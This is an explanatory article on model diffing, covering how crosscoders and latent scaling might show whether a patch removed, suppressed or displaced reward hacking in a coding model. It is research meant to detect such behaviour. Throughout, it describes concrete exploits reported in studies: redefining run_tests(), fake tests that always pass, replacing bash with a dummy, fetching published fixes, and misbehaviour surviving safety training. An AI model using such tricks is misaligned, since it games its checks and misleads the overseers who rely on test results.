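# Comparing a reward-hacking model with its corrected version: crosscoders and activation differences

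## The question a patch leaves open

Reward hacking is behaviour in which an AI model gets a high training reward without doing the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If a wrong answer passes the program's check, training makes wrong answers of that kind more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) classes reward hacking as the kind of specification gaming in which the model cheats the scoring mechanism. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective but missing its purpose. An exploit is one specific way of reward hacking.

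Coding tasks give the clearest cases because tests do the scoring. In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, a small open model called Qwen3-4B was trained on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A function named run_tests(), which the prompt mentioned by name, checked each solution. If the model's own code defined a function with that name, the new definition replaced the real one. Before training, the model exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its answers. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, the model had found it in every run. By the end, the model hacked about 79 percent of evaluation problems, meaning that its code passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests.

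Some of the fake tests returned immediately without checking anything, some compared the solution with a few hard-coded answers, and some printed results where they should have raised an error. A copy of the model trained on the same puzzles without the loophole almost never hacked, so confusion about the instructions does not explain this behavior.

A developer who finds such an exploit will usually patch the model with further training, using a fixed reward or corrected examples, meant to stop the exploit. This leaves three checkpoints: the ancestor, saved before the model learned the exploit; the hacking checkpoint, saved after it did; and the patched checkpoint, saved after the corrective training. For Qwen3-4B, the untrained model is the ancestor and the 79-percent model is the hacking checkpoint. There is no patched checkpoint because the remedies in that benchmark (penalising or discarding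 answers that a monitor flagged) were applied during training. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a hacking checkpoint with its patched version using a crosscoder, a tool that describes the internal activations of two models with one shared set of features. Most of the relevant evidence comes from similar cases, some closer than others.

Fixing the reward is difficult. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined a common repair method, in which one language model writes a new test to block an exploit and another judges whether the test does so. Running the code showed whether 61 of the judge's favourable verdicts were correct, and 30 of them were wrong. The judge reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was. A developer who trusts such a judge may therefore patch a model with a reward that still reinforces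 the exploit.

### Three results that look alike from outside

Suppose the rate of detected hacking falls from 79 percent to 1 percent after the patch. The training may have removed whatever mechanism inside the model produced the hacking. Or it may have suppressed that mechanism, which survives but no longer drives behaviour, at least in the situations the patch covered. The model may also have switched to a different exploit that the developer has not yet found.

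The fall in the detected rate doesn't show whether the patch removed the hacking, suppressed it, or led the model to switch exploits. The detected rate is roughly how often the model hacks on the evaluation prompts multiplied by the share of those hacks the detector recognises. Removal makes the model hack less on all prompts, while suppression may do so only on the evaluation prompts. If the model has switched exploits, it may still hack as often, but the detector recognises far fewer of the hacks. For example, a detector that looks for a redefined `run_tests()` will miss a solution that leaves the tests alone and reads the expected answers from a file.

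In the Qwen3-4B runs where hacking emerged despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and the end of training. In one of these runs, the model's answers had grown unusually long, and the monitor, itself a language model, handled long answers badly. There were few runs, so this is at best suggestive evidence that detectors become less accurate during training.

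Switching between exploits is easier to document. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the code that tested them. In the first ten or so training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new checks. They went back to honest attempts for about fifteen steps, but the puzzles were too hard for them to earn much reward, so they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds. A developer who looked at step 20 would have seen hacking in decline. However, nobody had patched these models, and the first exploit failed without any intervention.

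Yudelson and Ivanov describe a case closer to a patch in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They built an environment with many tests that a model could neither overwrite nor special-case, expecting this to block any universal trick. But the open model GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace bash, the program that ran the test commands, with a dummy that always reported success. Developers of deployed models meet the same problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes coding agents that obtained the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. The team's checks found many exploit paths that its existing clean-up did not cover. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that closing known leaks before training helps, but that some shortcuts emerge from how the agent gathers information as it improves,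 and hardening the task cannot fully eliminate those.

The best-known evidence for suppression comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about some exploits, either through its prompt or through synthetic documents mixed into its training, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that those exploits could beat. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who rebuilt the pipeline at the UK AI Security Institute, list three exploits in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026): an object that counts as equal to anything, an early exit that reports success before the tests run, and a configuration file that rewrites the test report to "passed". Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained,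 including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

Anthropic then gave these models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic evaluations, in which the model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The 70 percent figure is for the worst evaluation, not the average, and it measures the wider misbehaviour, not the rate of test-cheating. The safety training was not strictly a patch, since it did not target a particular exploit, but the result should still worry a developer because the model passes the tests most like its corrective training and fails others.

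It is unclear how general the result is. Golechha and colleagues got open models to hack reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of their most misaligned models scored 65 percent on an evaluation about framing a colleague and 2.5 percent on a standard set of questions about values and wishes. Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no wider misbehaviour in two models that hacked often. They explain this by proposing that the models had learned a toolkit of specific tricks and a slight inclination to use them, but no general disposition to cheat. If they are right, "removal" may mean different things in different models. Training away a general disposition would deal with many exploits at once, whereas training away one trick leaves the others in place.

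Dubiński and colleagues also tested suppression directly, though with insecure code instead of reward hacking. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Malicious answers to ordinary questions nearly disappeared. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the coding data, the rate rose about tenfold, but only to 0.41 percent. The effect was far larger when they mixed the harmful and harmless data in a single training run. With 90 percent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions and to 25 percent under the coding prompt.

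Behavioural testing can therefore show that a behaviour was only suppressed, if the tester happens to try the right cue, but it cannot show that the behaviour was removed, because nobody can try every cue. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a practitioner who has not seen the harmful data would guess the cues that matter. This is the main reason to look inside the model.

### Activations, directions and latents

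A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model often used in this research, that vector has 2,304 entries. A single entry seldom has a meaning a person could name. Researchers mostly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the concept is stronger at a token the further the token's activation extends along that direction.

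Wu and Tang show how to find such a direction. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. In one pair, the first sentence reasons that closing support tickets without fixing anything will raise a score, and its partner that the point is to fix the problem. They took the activation $h_i^+$ at the last token of each cheating sentence and $h_i^-$ at the last token of its honest partner, and averaged the differences over $N = 60$ pairs:

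$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

The score of any new activation $h$ is its dot product with this "shortcut" direction, $h \cdot d$. The cheating sentence scored higher in all 20 held-out pairs. Although none of the sentences were about code, the score rose with the hacking rate when the models trained on programming puzzles. It separated hacking attempts from the rest with an AUC of 97 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), while directions for unrelated traits such as verbosity or formality reached 51 to 57.

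This method finds only concepts that a researcher thought to write sentences about, so it is poorly suited to finding an exploit that nobody has noticed. Listing all of a model's directions without such sentences is hard because a model seems to use far more concepts than its activations have entries. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model gives concepts nearly perpendicular directions. A high-dimensional space has room for a great many of these. The concepts interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable because only a few are present at any one token. Linear directions and superposition are both still partly conjecture, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists them under "core hypotheses".

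A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo the crowding. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of dictionary entry $j$, and $f_j$ is how strongly that entry is active, which is never negative. Training pushes the sum towards the true activation while keeping most of the $f_j$ at zero, typically leaving around a hundred active at a token. Each entry, with its strength and direction, is called a latent. Ideally a latent stands for one concept, and researchers judge this by looking at the texts that activate it. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe a latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that reached a strength of 48 on a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower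 in Texas and stayed at zero when the sentence placed it in Paris. They interpret it as a latent for false information.

The sum of the latents' contributions never matches the activation exactly. Barez and colleagues list faults such as latents that duplicate or absorb one another and latents that change with the random seed used in training.

### Why compare two versions

Explaining every latent in a model is a very large job, and most latents have nothing to do with cheating. Model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what changed inside it, may take less work. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning uses far less computing power than pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires general knowledge, so the changes from fine-tuning should be limited in scope and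 easier to explain than the whole model. A patch is often a short fine-tuning run aimed at one behaviour, so it should change even less.

The argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a small amount of training makes a small and legible change, mostly by repurposing abilities the model already had. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies that support this view but consider the evidence inconclusive. One result from reward hacking fits it well. Wu and Tang computed their shortcut direction separately in the model before training and in the model that had learned to hack, and the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The model already had the concept before it learned to hack, and training changed how strongly the model used it.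 This supports the argument but is a problem for the method, because a comparison that looks for new concepts in the hacking model, or for missing ones in the patched model, could find nothing even though behaviour had changed a great deal.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2025 paper on models trained to reason at length, raises a related objection. Diffing methods such as crosscoders assume that linear features can account for the difference between two models, but training might instead teach a rule for when to use mechanisms that both models share. A patch could likewise teach a model to solve problems honestly whenever the prompt resembles the corrected examples, and that rule might not appear as a separate direction.

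The comparison also depends on the choice of text, because both versions must process the same text and it can detect only what that text activates in them. A developer who cannot guess the cue that would bring the hacking back may leave it out of the text. Model diffing then helps only if the surviving mechanism still affects the activations on texts where the model behaves well.

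## How a crosscoder compares two checkpoints

A crosscoder is a single sparse autoencoder for both the hacking checkpoint and the patched checkpoint. Each latent has one activation strength, which the models share, and two directions, one for each model. Researchers look for changes by comparing the lengths of the two directions and the angle between them. A developer could instead train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but the two dictionaries would be hard to compare because entry 500 in one need not correspond to entry 500 in the other.

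### From a text to two reconstructions

The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same passage and records each one's activation at a single layer for every token $x$, written $h^{H}(x)$ for the hacking checkpoint and $h^{P}(x)$ for the patched one. Because the checkpoints come from one model, they split text into the same tokens and have activations of the same size, so the vectors pair up directly.

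An encoder then compresses each pair into one list of latent strengths. For latent $j$, the strength is

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{H}\cdot h^{H}(x) + e_j^{P}\cdot h^{P}(x) + b_j\right)$$

The vectors $e_j^{H}$ and $e_j^{P}$ and the constant $b_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Either activation alone can make the latent active if it has a large enough component along the matching encoder vector.

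A decoder turns the list back into two activations:

$$\hat h^{H}(x) = b^{H} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{H} \qquad\qquad \hat h^{P}(x) = b^{P} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{P}$$

Here $d_j^{H}$ and $d_j^{P}$ are latent $j$'s decoder vectors for the two models. The constants $b^{H}$ and $b^{P}$ account for the part of each model's activations that is the same at every token. Both sums use the same strengths $f_j(x)$, so any difference between the two reconstructions comes from the decoder vectors and the constants.

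Suppose one latent stands for making a test pass without solving the problem, and its decoder vector has length 2.0 for the hacking checkpoint and 0.3 for the patched one. At a token where the latent's strength is 4, it adds a vector of length 8 to the hacking checkpoint's reconstruction and one of length 1.2 to the patched checkpoint's.

### Why the penalty adds two lengths

A crosscoder's training has the same two aims as an SAE's, accuracy and sparsity. The method comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained it with the following loss, averaged over tokens:

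$$L = \|h^{H}-\hat h^{H}\|^2 + \|h^{P}-\hat h^{P}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{H}\| + \|d_j^{P}\|\right)$$

Double bars mean the length, or norm, of a vector. The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, which adds an amount for each active latent in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The penalty includes the decoder lengths because training could otherwise halve every strength and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstructions unchanged. The test-passing latent above adds $4 \times (2.0 + 0.3) \times \lambda = 9.2\lambda$ to the loss.

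Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that a crosscoder produces exclusive latents when its penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors separately. It doesn't produce them when the penalty joins the two vectors end to end and uses the length of the result, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{H}\|^2 + \|d_j^{P}\|^2}$. The joint penalty makes the crosscoder an ordinary SAE on the joined activations. Lindsey and colleagues note that this version reaches a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active latents.

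The sum of the lengths penalizes a short vector more than the joint length does. In the example, the patched checkpoint's vector of length 0.3 adds 0.3 to the sum, but it raises the joint length only from 2.0 to about 2.02. Under the joint rule, the penalty for a little extra length falls towards zero as the vector shrinks, so there is almost no pressure in training to remove a short vector. Under the sum, each unit of length adds the same penalty however short the vector is. The vector stays above zero only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty, so it goes to zero if the patched checkpoint doesn't use the latent.

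The joint rule also discourages splitting a concept into two latents. It gives a penalty of 1.41 to a shared latent with a decoder vector of length 1 for each model, and a penalty of 2 to two exclusive latents that represent the same concept. The sum gives both arrangements a penalty of 2, so it allows more exclusive latents, including spurious ones. Minder and colleagues identify two such errors: complete shrinkage, in which the penalty shrinks a model's decoder vector to zero although that model has the concept, and latent decoupling, in which different latents represent the same concept in each model.

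### A budget instead of a penalty

To avoid these errors, Minder and colleagues tried BatchTopK, a rule that gives the crosscoder a fixed budget of active latents. For every latent at every token, it computes the same product that the L1 loss penalises:

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{H}\| + \|d_j^{P}\|\right)$$

In a batch of $n$ tokens, the rule keeps the $n \times k$ largest values and sets the other strengths to zero. With $k = 100$ and 1,000 tokens, it keeps 100,000 values, and a complicated token might use 300 of them while a simple one uses 20. The loss then consists of the reconstruction errors and a small term that reactivates latents that have stopped firing. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a token's latents do not depend on the other tokens in its batch.

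BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize the length of decoder vectors, so nothing pushes a short one all the way to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) report in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that exact zeros practically never occur in a standard crosscoder of this kind. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, two models from different companies, and took the 500 latents most skewed towards each model. In these latents, the shorter decoder vector was still very roughly an eighth to a fifth as long as the longer one.

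Both kinds of crosscoder favour shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent lowers the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. The crosscoder selects the shared latent because its total reduction is larger, at 1.2. Ranking the latents separately for each model removes this advantage, but when Minder and colleagues tried it, the additional exclusive latents were more affected by decoupling and the number of genuinely exclusive latents did not rise.

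Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the same pressure under the L1 loss and suggest that exclusive latents must fire more often to be worth learning. In small models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on seemingly unrelated texts. This makes them harder to interpret, although they are the latents a developer most wants to understand.

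The preference for shared latents matters especially for a patch, which may change the model very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that narrow fine-tuning causes rare, small shifts that contribute little to the reconstruction error. A standard crosscoder can therefore use nearly all its capacity for shared latents and miss the change with little loss of accuracy. They and others have built variants that reserve part of the dictionary for differences between the checkpoints.

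### Comparing the lengths

Once the crosscoder is trained, researchers classify each latent by its relative decoder norm. Minder and colleagues use the formula below, written here for a patch:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{P}\| - \|d_j^{H}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{P}\|, \|d_j^{H}\|\right)}\right)$$

A score of 0 means that only the hacking checkpoint has a decoder vector for the latent, 1 means that only the patched checkpoint has one, and 0.5 means that the two vectors are equally long. By the usual cut-offs, latents that score from 0 to 0.1 are exclusive to the hacking checkpoint, those from 0.4 to 0.6 are shared, and those from 0.9 to 1 are exclusive to the patched checkpoint. Latents with other scores are left unclassified.

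For the test-passing latent, the difference in length is $0.3 - 2.0 = -1.7$. Dividing by the larger length, 2.0, gives $-0.85$, so the score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 0.85) = 0.075$ and the latent counts as hacking-only. If the patched vector had length 1.0, the score would be 0.25 and the latent would not belong to any class. A latent is exclusive if its shorter vector is at most a fifth as long as its longer one, and shared if it is at least four fifths as long.

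These cut-offs do not apply to every paper. Kassem and colleagues, and Jiralerspong and Bricken, divide one model's length by the sum of both lengths. On their scale the same latent scores $0.3 / 2.3 = 0.13$, which is outside the 0 to 0.1 band. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use stricter limits of 0.05 and 0.95. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits its limits separately for each pair of models and layer.

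Fitted cut-offs have a practical advantage over fixed ones because the whole distribution of scores can shift. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in a chat model than in its base model, which moved even the shared latents' scores above 0.5. If a patch changed the overall size of activations, fixed cut-offs would misclassify latents near the boundaries.

### Comparing the angles

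The relative decoder norm does not register a change of direction. Take decoder vectors with only two entries, $(3, 4)$ for the hacking checkpoint and $(4, -3)$ for the patched one. Both have length 5, so the latent scores exactly 0.5, yet the vectors are perpendicular. Researchers therefore also compute the cosine between a shared latent's two decoder vectors:

$$\cos_j = \frac{d_j^{H} \cdot d_j^{P}}{\|d_j^{H}\|\,\|d_j^{P}\|}$$

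The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a cosine very close to 0, so even 0.5 indicates a substantial relation.

Lindsey and colleagues interpreted a high cosine as a sign that a latent represents the same concept and has the same function in both models. A few thousand of their shared latents had very low or negative cosines. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that such latents often respond to a single token in a specific context, so a low cosine does not necessarily indicate an important change in behaviour.

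What counts as a low cosine also depends on the crosscoder. When Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 90 percent of the shared latents in their L1 crosscoder had a cosine above 0.9, but only 61 percent did in their BatchTopK crosscoder. A developer who found many shared latents below 0.9 after a patch could not attribute them to the patch without knowing how many the same kind of crosscoder produces for two checkpoints that barely differ.

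### The first results

Lindsey and colleagues first developed crosscoders to follow concepts across the layers of a single model, then applied them to two models. They trained one with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear clusters, with four to five thousand latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the latents exclusive to the base model represented conversations that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. The researchers stressed that they had selected their examples, that most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, and that the work was preliminary.

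Within days, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, for which they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found the same three clusters, and the shared latents were mostly well aligned, but about 225 latents were exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model. Minder and colleagues applied their own cut-offs to this crosscoder and counted 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents, with 1,369 in no class.

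The choice of sparsity rule mattered far more than the cut-offs. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 latents, on the same layer of the same two Gemma models, using the same text. The L1 version had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model. The BatchTopK version had 134 and 5. The size of the clusters in the 2024 results therefore depends heavily on the loss, not just on the models.

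### Choosing a layer, a dictionary and a text

Most researchers take activations from the middle of the model, such as layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, because they expect representations to be richest there. A crosscoder trained on one layer can miss a change that appears only in later layers, and Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies finding that fine-tuning often changes the upper layers most. A developer with enough computing power could train a separate crosscoder at each of several layers.

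Dictionary size, text and number of tokens vary more:

| Study | Models | Latents | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 16,384 | 400 million tokens, half general text, half chat logs |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 73,728 | 100 million tokens each of web text and chat logs |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | 131,072 | 100 million paired tokens, half web text, half chat logs |
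| Kassem and colleagues | models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, before and after narrow fine-tuning | about 17,000 to 20,000 | about 200 million tokens of web text, chat logs, fine-tuning data and the models' own answers |

Larger dictionaries can represent rarer concepts, but Kassem and colleagues saw comparable performance when they increased their dictionary from 5 to 32 times the activation size. They used a modified crosscoder that reserves latents for differences between the models, so a standard crosscoder may still need a larger dictionary.

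Crosscoders for small models require a moderate amount of compute. Minder and colleagues estimate eight hours on one high-end GPU to collect each Gemma model's activations and about ten hours to train each crosscoder. Training can fail for mundane reasons. They found that the initial length of the weights was crucial, and for an 8-billion-parameter model they started with a limit of 1,000 active latents per token and lowered it to 200 to prevent latents from becoming permanently inactive.

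When comparing a model with its patched version, the choice of training text needs the most thought. Web pages and chat logs contain few coding tasks in which a model could overwrite the tests, so a crosscoder trained on them might never learn a latent for that exploit. Kassem and colleagues include the fine-tuning data when they have it, although leaving it out did not change their results qualitatively. They also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers. Applied to a patch, this second method would run both checkpoints on the hacking checkpoint's own solutions.

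Gemma 2's official chat format often broke the base model, so Kissane and colleagues replaced it with plain speaker labels. They may have missed some latents as a result. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, which used the official format, 40 percent of the latents exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on the format's special markers. Hacking and patched checkpoints normally use the same format, so this problem should not arise when comparing them.

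After training, a developer should check how much of the variance in the activations the crosscoder explains. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder explained about 78 percent, and Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder about 88 percent. The latents don't capture the rest, which could include most of a small change made by a patch.

### The tempting conclusions about a patch

When a crosscoder compares a hacking checkpoint with a patched one, each class of latent has an obvious interpretation, which may be wrong. A hacking-only latent that fires on exploits would suggest that the patch removed the exploit. A patched-only latent would suggest that the patch taught the model something new, which might be an honest habit, a mechanism that suppresses the old exploit, or a different exploit. A shared latent with a high cosine would suggest that the hacking mechanism survived and the patch only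 suppressed it.

The last inference is the easiest to challenge. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction existed before their models learned to hack. A patched checkpoint that had returned exactly to its ancestor's honest behaviour would therefore still have that direction, and the crosscoder would probably give it a shared latent.

A hacking-only latent is also weaker evidence than it appears that the patch removed a concept. Suppose both checkpoints represent a concept in the same direction, but the patched one activates it on fewer texts. Minder and colleagues argue that an ideal crosscoder would then learn a shared latent for the texts where both models use the concept and exclusive latents for the texts where only one does. The hacking checkpoint would have an exclusive latent for an exploit that the patched checkpoint could still use in other situations. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation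 that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different texts.

Finding no exclusive latents would be just as ambiguous. In a patch comparison, the hacking checkpoint takes the place of the base model. The Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder had only five latents exclusive to the base model out of 73,728, even though chat training changes a model far more than most patches do. A reader of the open replication suggested that if fine-tuning made a concept active at every token, the crosscoder could absorb it into the decoder's constant. Likewise, if a patch shifted every activation by the same amount, the shift could end up in $b^{P}$ instead of in any latent.

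## Why latents are wrongly called shared or exclusive, and how latent scaling checks them

A crosscoder's classes depend on the lengths of its decoder vectors, which training sets to make the loss small, so they do not directly measure how much of a concept each checkpoint has. A latent in the wrong class can mislead a developer about a patch in two ways. In a false removal, the patch seems to have deleted a concept because its latent looks hacking-only, although the patched checkpoint still has the concept. In a false novelty, the patch seems to have added a concept because its latent looks patched-only, although the hacking checkpoint already had it. False removal is the more serious error because it can end an investigation that should have continued, while false novelty only takes some of an analyst's time.

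### Complete shrinkage

Consider one latent in an L1 crosscoder that has strength 1 whenever its concept is present. In one of the checkpoints, the concept adds a vector of length $c$ to the activation. The latent's decoder vector for that checkpoint points the right way and has length $a$, so it fails to reconstruct a length of $c - a$. If $L$ is the penalty for each unit of decoder length, this checkpoint adds the following to the loss:

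$$(c-a)^2 + L\,a$$

The slope with respect to $a$ is $-2(c-a) + L$, which is zero at $a = c - L/2$. A length cannot be negative, so the best decoder length is

$$a^{*} = \max\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{L}{2}\right)$$

The two checkpoints have separate decoder vectors, so the formula applies to each one. Let $L = 2$, and suppose that the concept of making a test pass without solving the problem contributes 3 in the hacking checkpoint and 0.9 in the patched one. The best length is $3 - 1 = 2$ for the hacking checkpoint and 0 for the patched one, because $0.9 - 1$ is negative. Keeping the patched vector at its true length of 0.9 would remove a squared error of 0.81 but add a penalty of 1.8. The relative decoder norm is therefore 0, and the patch seems to have deleted the concept, although the patched checkpoint retains 30 percent of it.

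Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The missing 0.9 ends up in the patched checkpoint's reconstruction error. (Their loss gives each error term a weight of one half, so with squared errors the formula subtracts $L$ instead of $L/2$.)

A latent can be misclassified even if neither of its decoder vectors shrinks to zero. If the concept contributed 1.4 in the patched checkpoint, nearly half as much as in the hacking checkpoint, its decoder vector there would have length 0.4. That is a fifth of the hacking checkpoint's 2, so the latent would still count as hacking-only. The classification also depends on the training setting $L$. With $L = 0.5$ and the original contributions of 3 and 0.9, the lengths would be 2.75 and 0.65, the score would be about 0.12, and the latent would belong to no class.

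Complete shrinkage makes a concept look removed when it is only weaker in the patched checkpoint. This is a serious problem for judging patches, because one that only suppresses an exploit may well leave a weakened trace of it. Complete shrinkage also makes a concept look new when it was only weaker in the hacking checkpoint. For example, an honest habit that contributed 0.9 before the patch and 3 after it would look like something the patch had created.

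BatchTopK has no such penalty on length, so the best lengths in the example are the true ones, 3 and 0.9, which give a score of 0.15. This score is just outside the hacking-only band, so a developer would at least see that the patched checkpoint has a decoder vector for the concept.

### Latent decoupling

Complete shrinkage affects a concept that one checkpoint has only weakly, whereas latent decoupling can affect a concept that is equally strong in both. In an appendix, Minder and colleagues consider a concept that two models represent in the same direction but activate on partly different texts. To illustrate their argument, suppose the concept has a decoder vector of length 1 and strength 1 wherever it is active. Both checkpoints activate it on 100 tokens, only the hacking checkpoint on another 20, and only the patched checkpoint on another 10.

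The most readable dictionary would have one shared latent for the 100 tokens and one exclusive latent for each checkpoint's own tokens. The shared latent has two decoder vectors, so its penalty over the 100 tokens is 200. The exclusive latents add 20 and 10, for a total of 230.

A dictionary with two latents does equally well. One is hacking-only and fires on all 120 tokens where the hacking checkpoint uses the concept. The other is patched-only and fires on all 110 tokens where the patched checkpoint uses it. The penalty is $120 + 110 = 230$ and the reconstructions are identical, so the L1 loss doesn't favor the readable version. The two-latent version also frees a dictionary entry for something else.

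The tie remains even if the concept fires on exactly the same tokens in both models. The crosscoder may therefore list a concept the patch didn't change once as hacking-only and once as patched-only. A developer could easily mistake this decoupling for the removal of one exploit and the adoption of another.

BatchTopK discourages decoupling because it limits the number of active latents. On the 100 common tokens, the readable dictionary uses one active latent and the two-latent dictionary uses two, so the readable one leaves more active latents available for other concepts. But the readable dictionary needs an extra entry, so decoupling may persist when dictionary entries are scarce.

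### Fitting a latent to the other checkpoint

Latent scaling is a check that Minder and colleagues devised for both errors. It takes a supposedly exclusive latent and measures how well its direction explains the other model's activations. Take a hacking-only latent with decoder vector $d$ and strengths $f(x_i)$ on $n$ tokens. The check finds the multiplier $\beta$ that brings the latent's contribution as close as possible to the patched checkpoint's activations:

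$$\beta^{P} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\|\beta f(x_i)\, d - h^{P}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares fit with one unknown. Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2 \|d\|^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f(x_i)\, d\cdot h^{P}(x_i) \;+\; \sum_i \|h^{P}(x_i)\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the solution:

$$\beta^{P} = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\; d\cdot h^{P}(x_i)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

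The numerator sums the components of the patched activations along $d$, weighted by the latent's activation on each token, so tokens where the latent is inactive contribute nothing. Because there is an exact formula, the check needs a pass over the stored activations but no further training.

If the patched checkpoint lacked the concept entirely, $\beta^P$ should be near zero. Superposition can keep it from being exactly zero, because another concept's direction may overlap with $d$. Minder and colleagues therefore compute $\beta^H$ in the same way from the hacking checkpoint's activations and use the ratio

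$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{P}}{\beta^{H}}$$

A ratio near 0 suggests the latent is specific to the hacking checkpoint, and a ratio near 1 suggests it is equally present in both checkpoints. For a patched-only latent, the ratio is computed with the two checkpoints swapped.

In the shrinkage example, the decoder vector has length 2 and the contributions are 3 and 0.9. The fits are $\beta^{H} = (3 \times 2)/2^2 = 1.5$ and $\beta^{P} = (0.9 \times 2)/2^2 = 0.45$, so $\nu = 0.3$, the true ratio of the contributions. The penalty $L$ no longer affects $\nu$ because the shrunken length cancels in the ratio. The hacking checkpoint's fit of 1.5 also shows that the surviving decoder vector is too short, since the fit has to lengthen it from 2 to 3.

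Minder and colleagues also give a simple interpretation of $\beta$. Suppose that the latent is either on or off, and that a model's activations contain the concept either at a fixed size $\alpha$ or not at all. Then

$$\beta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active})$$

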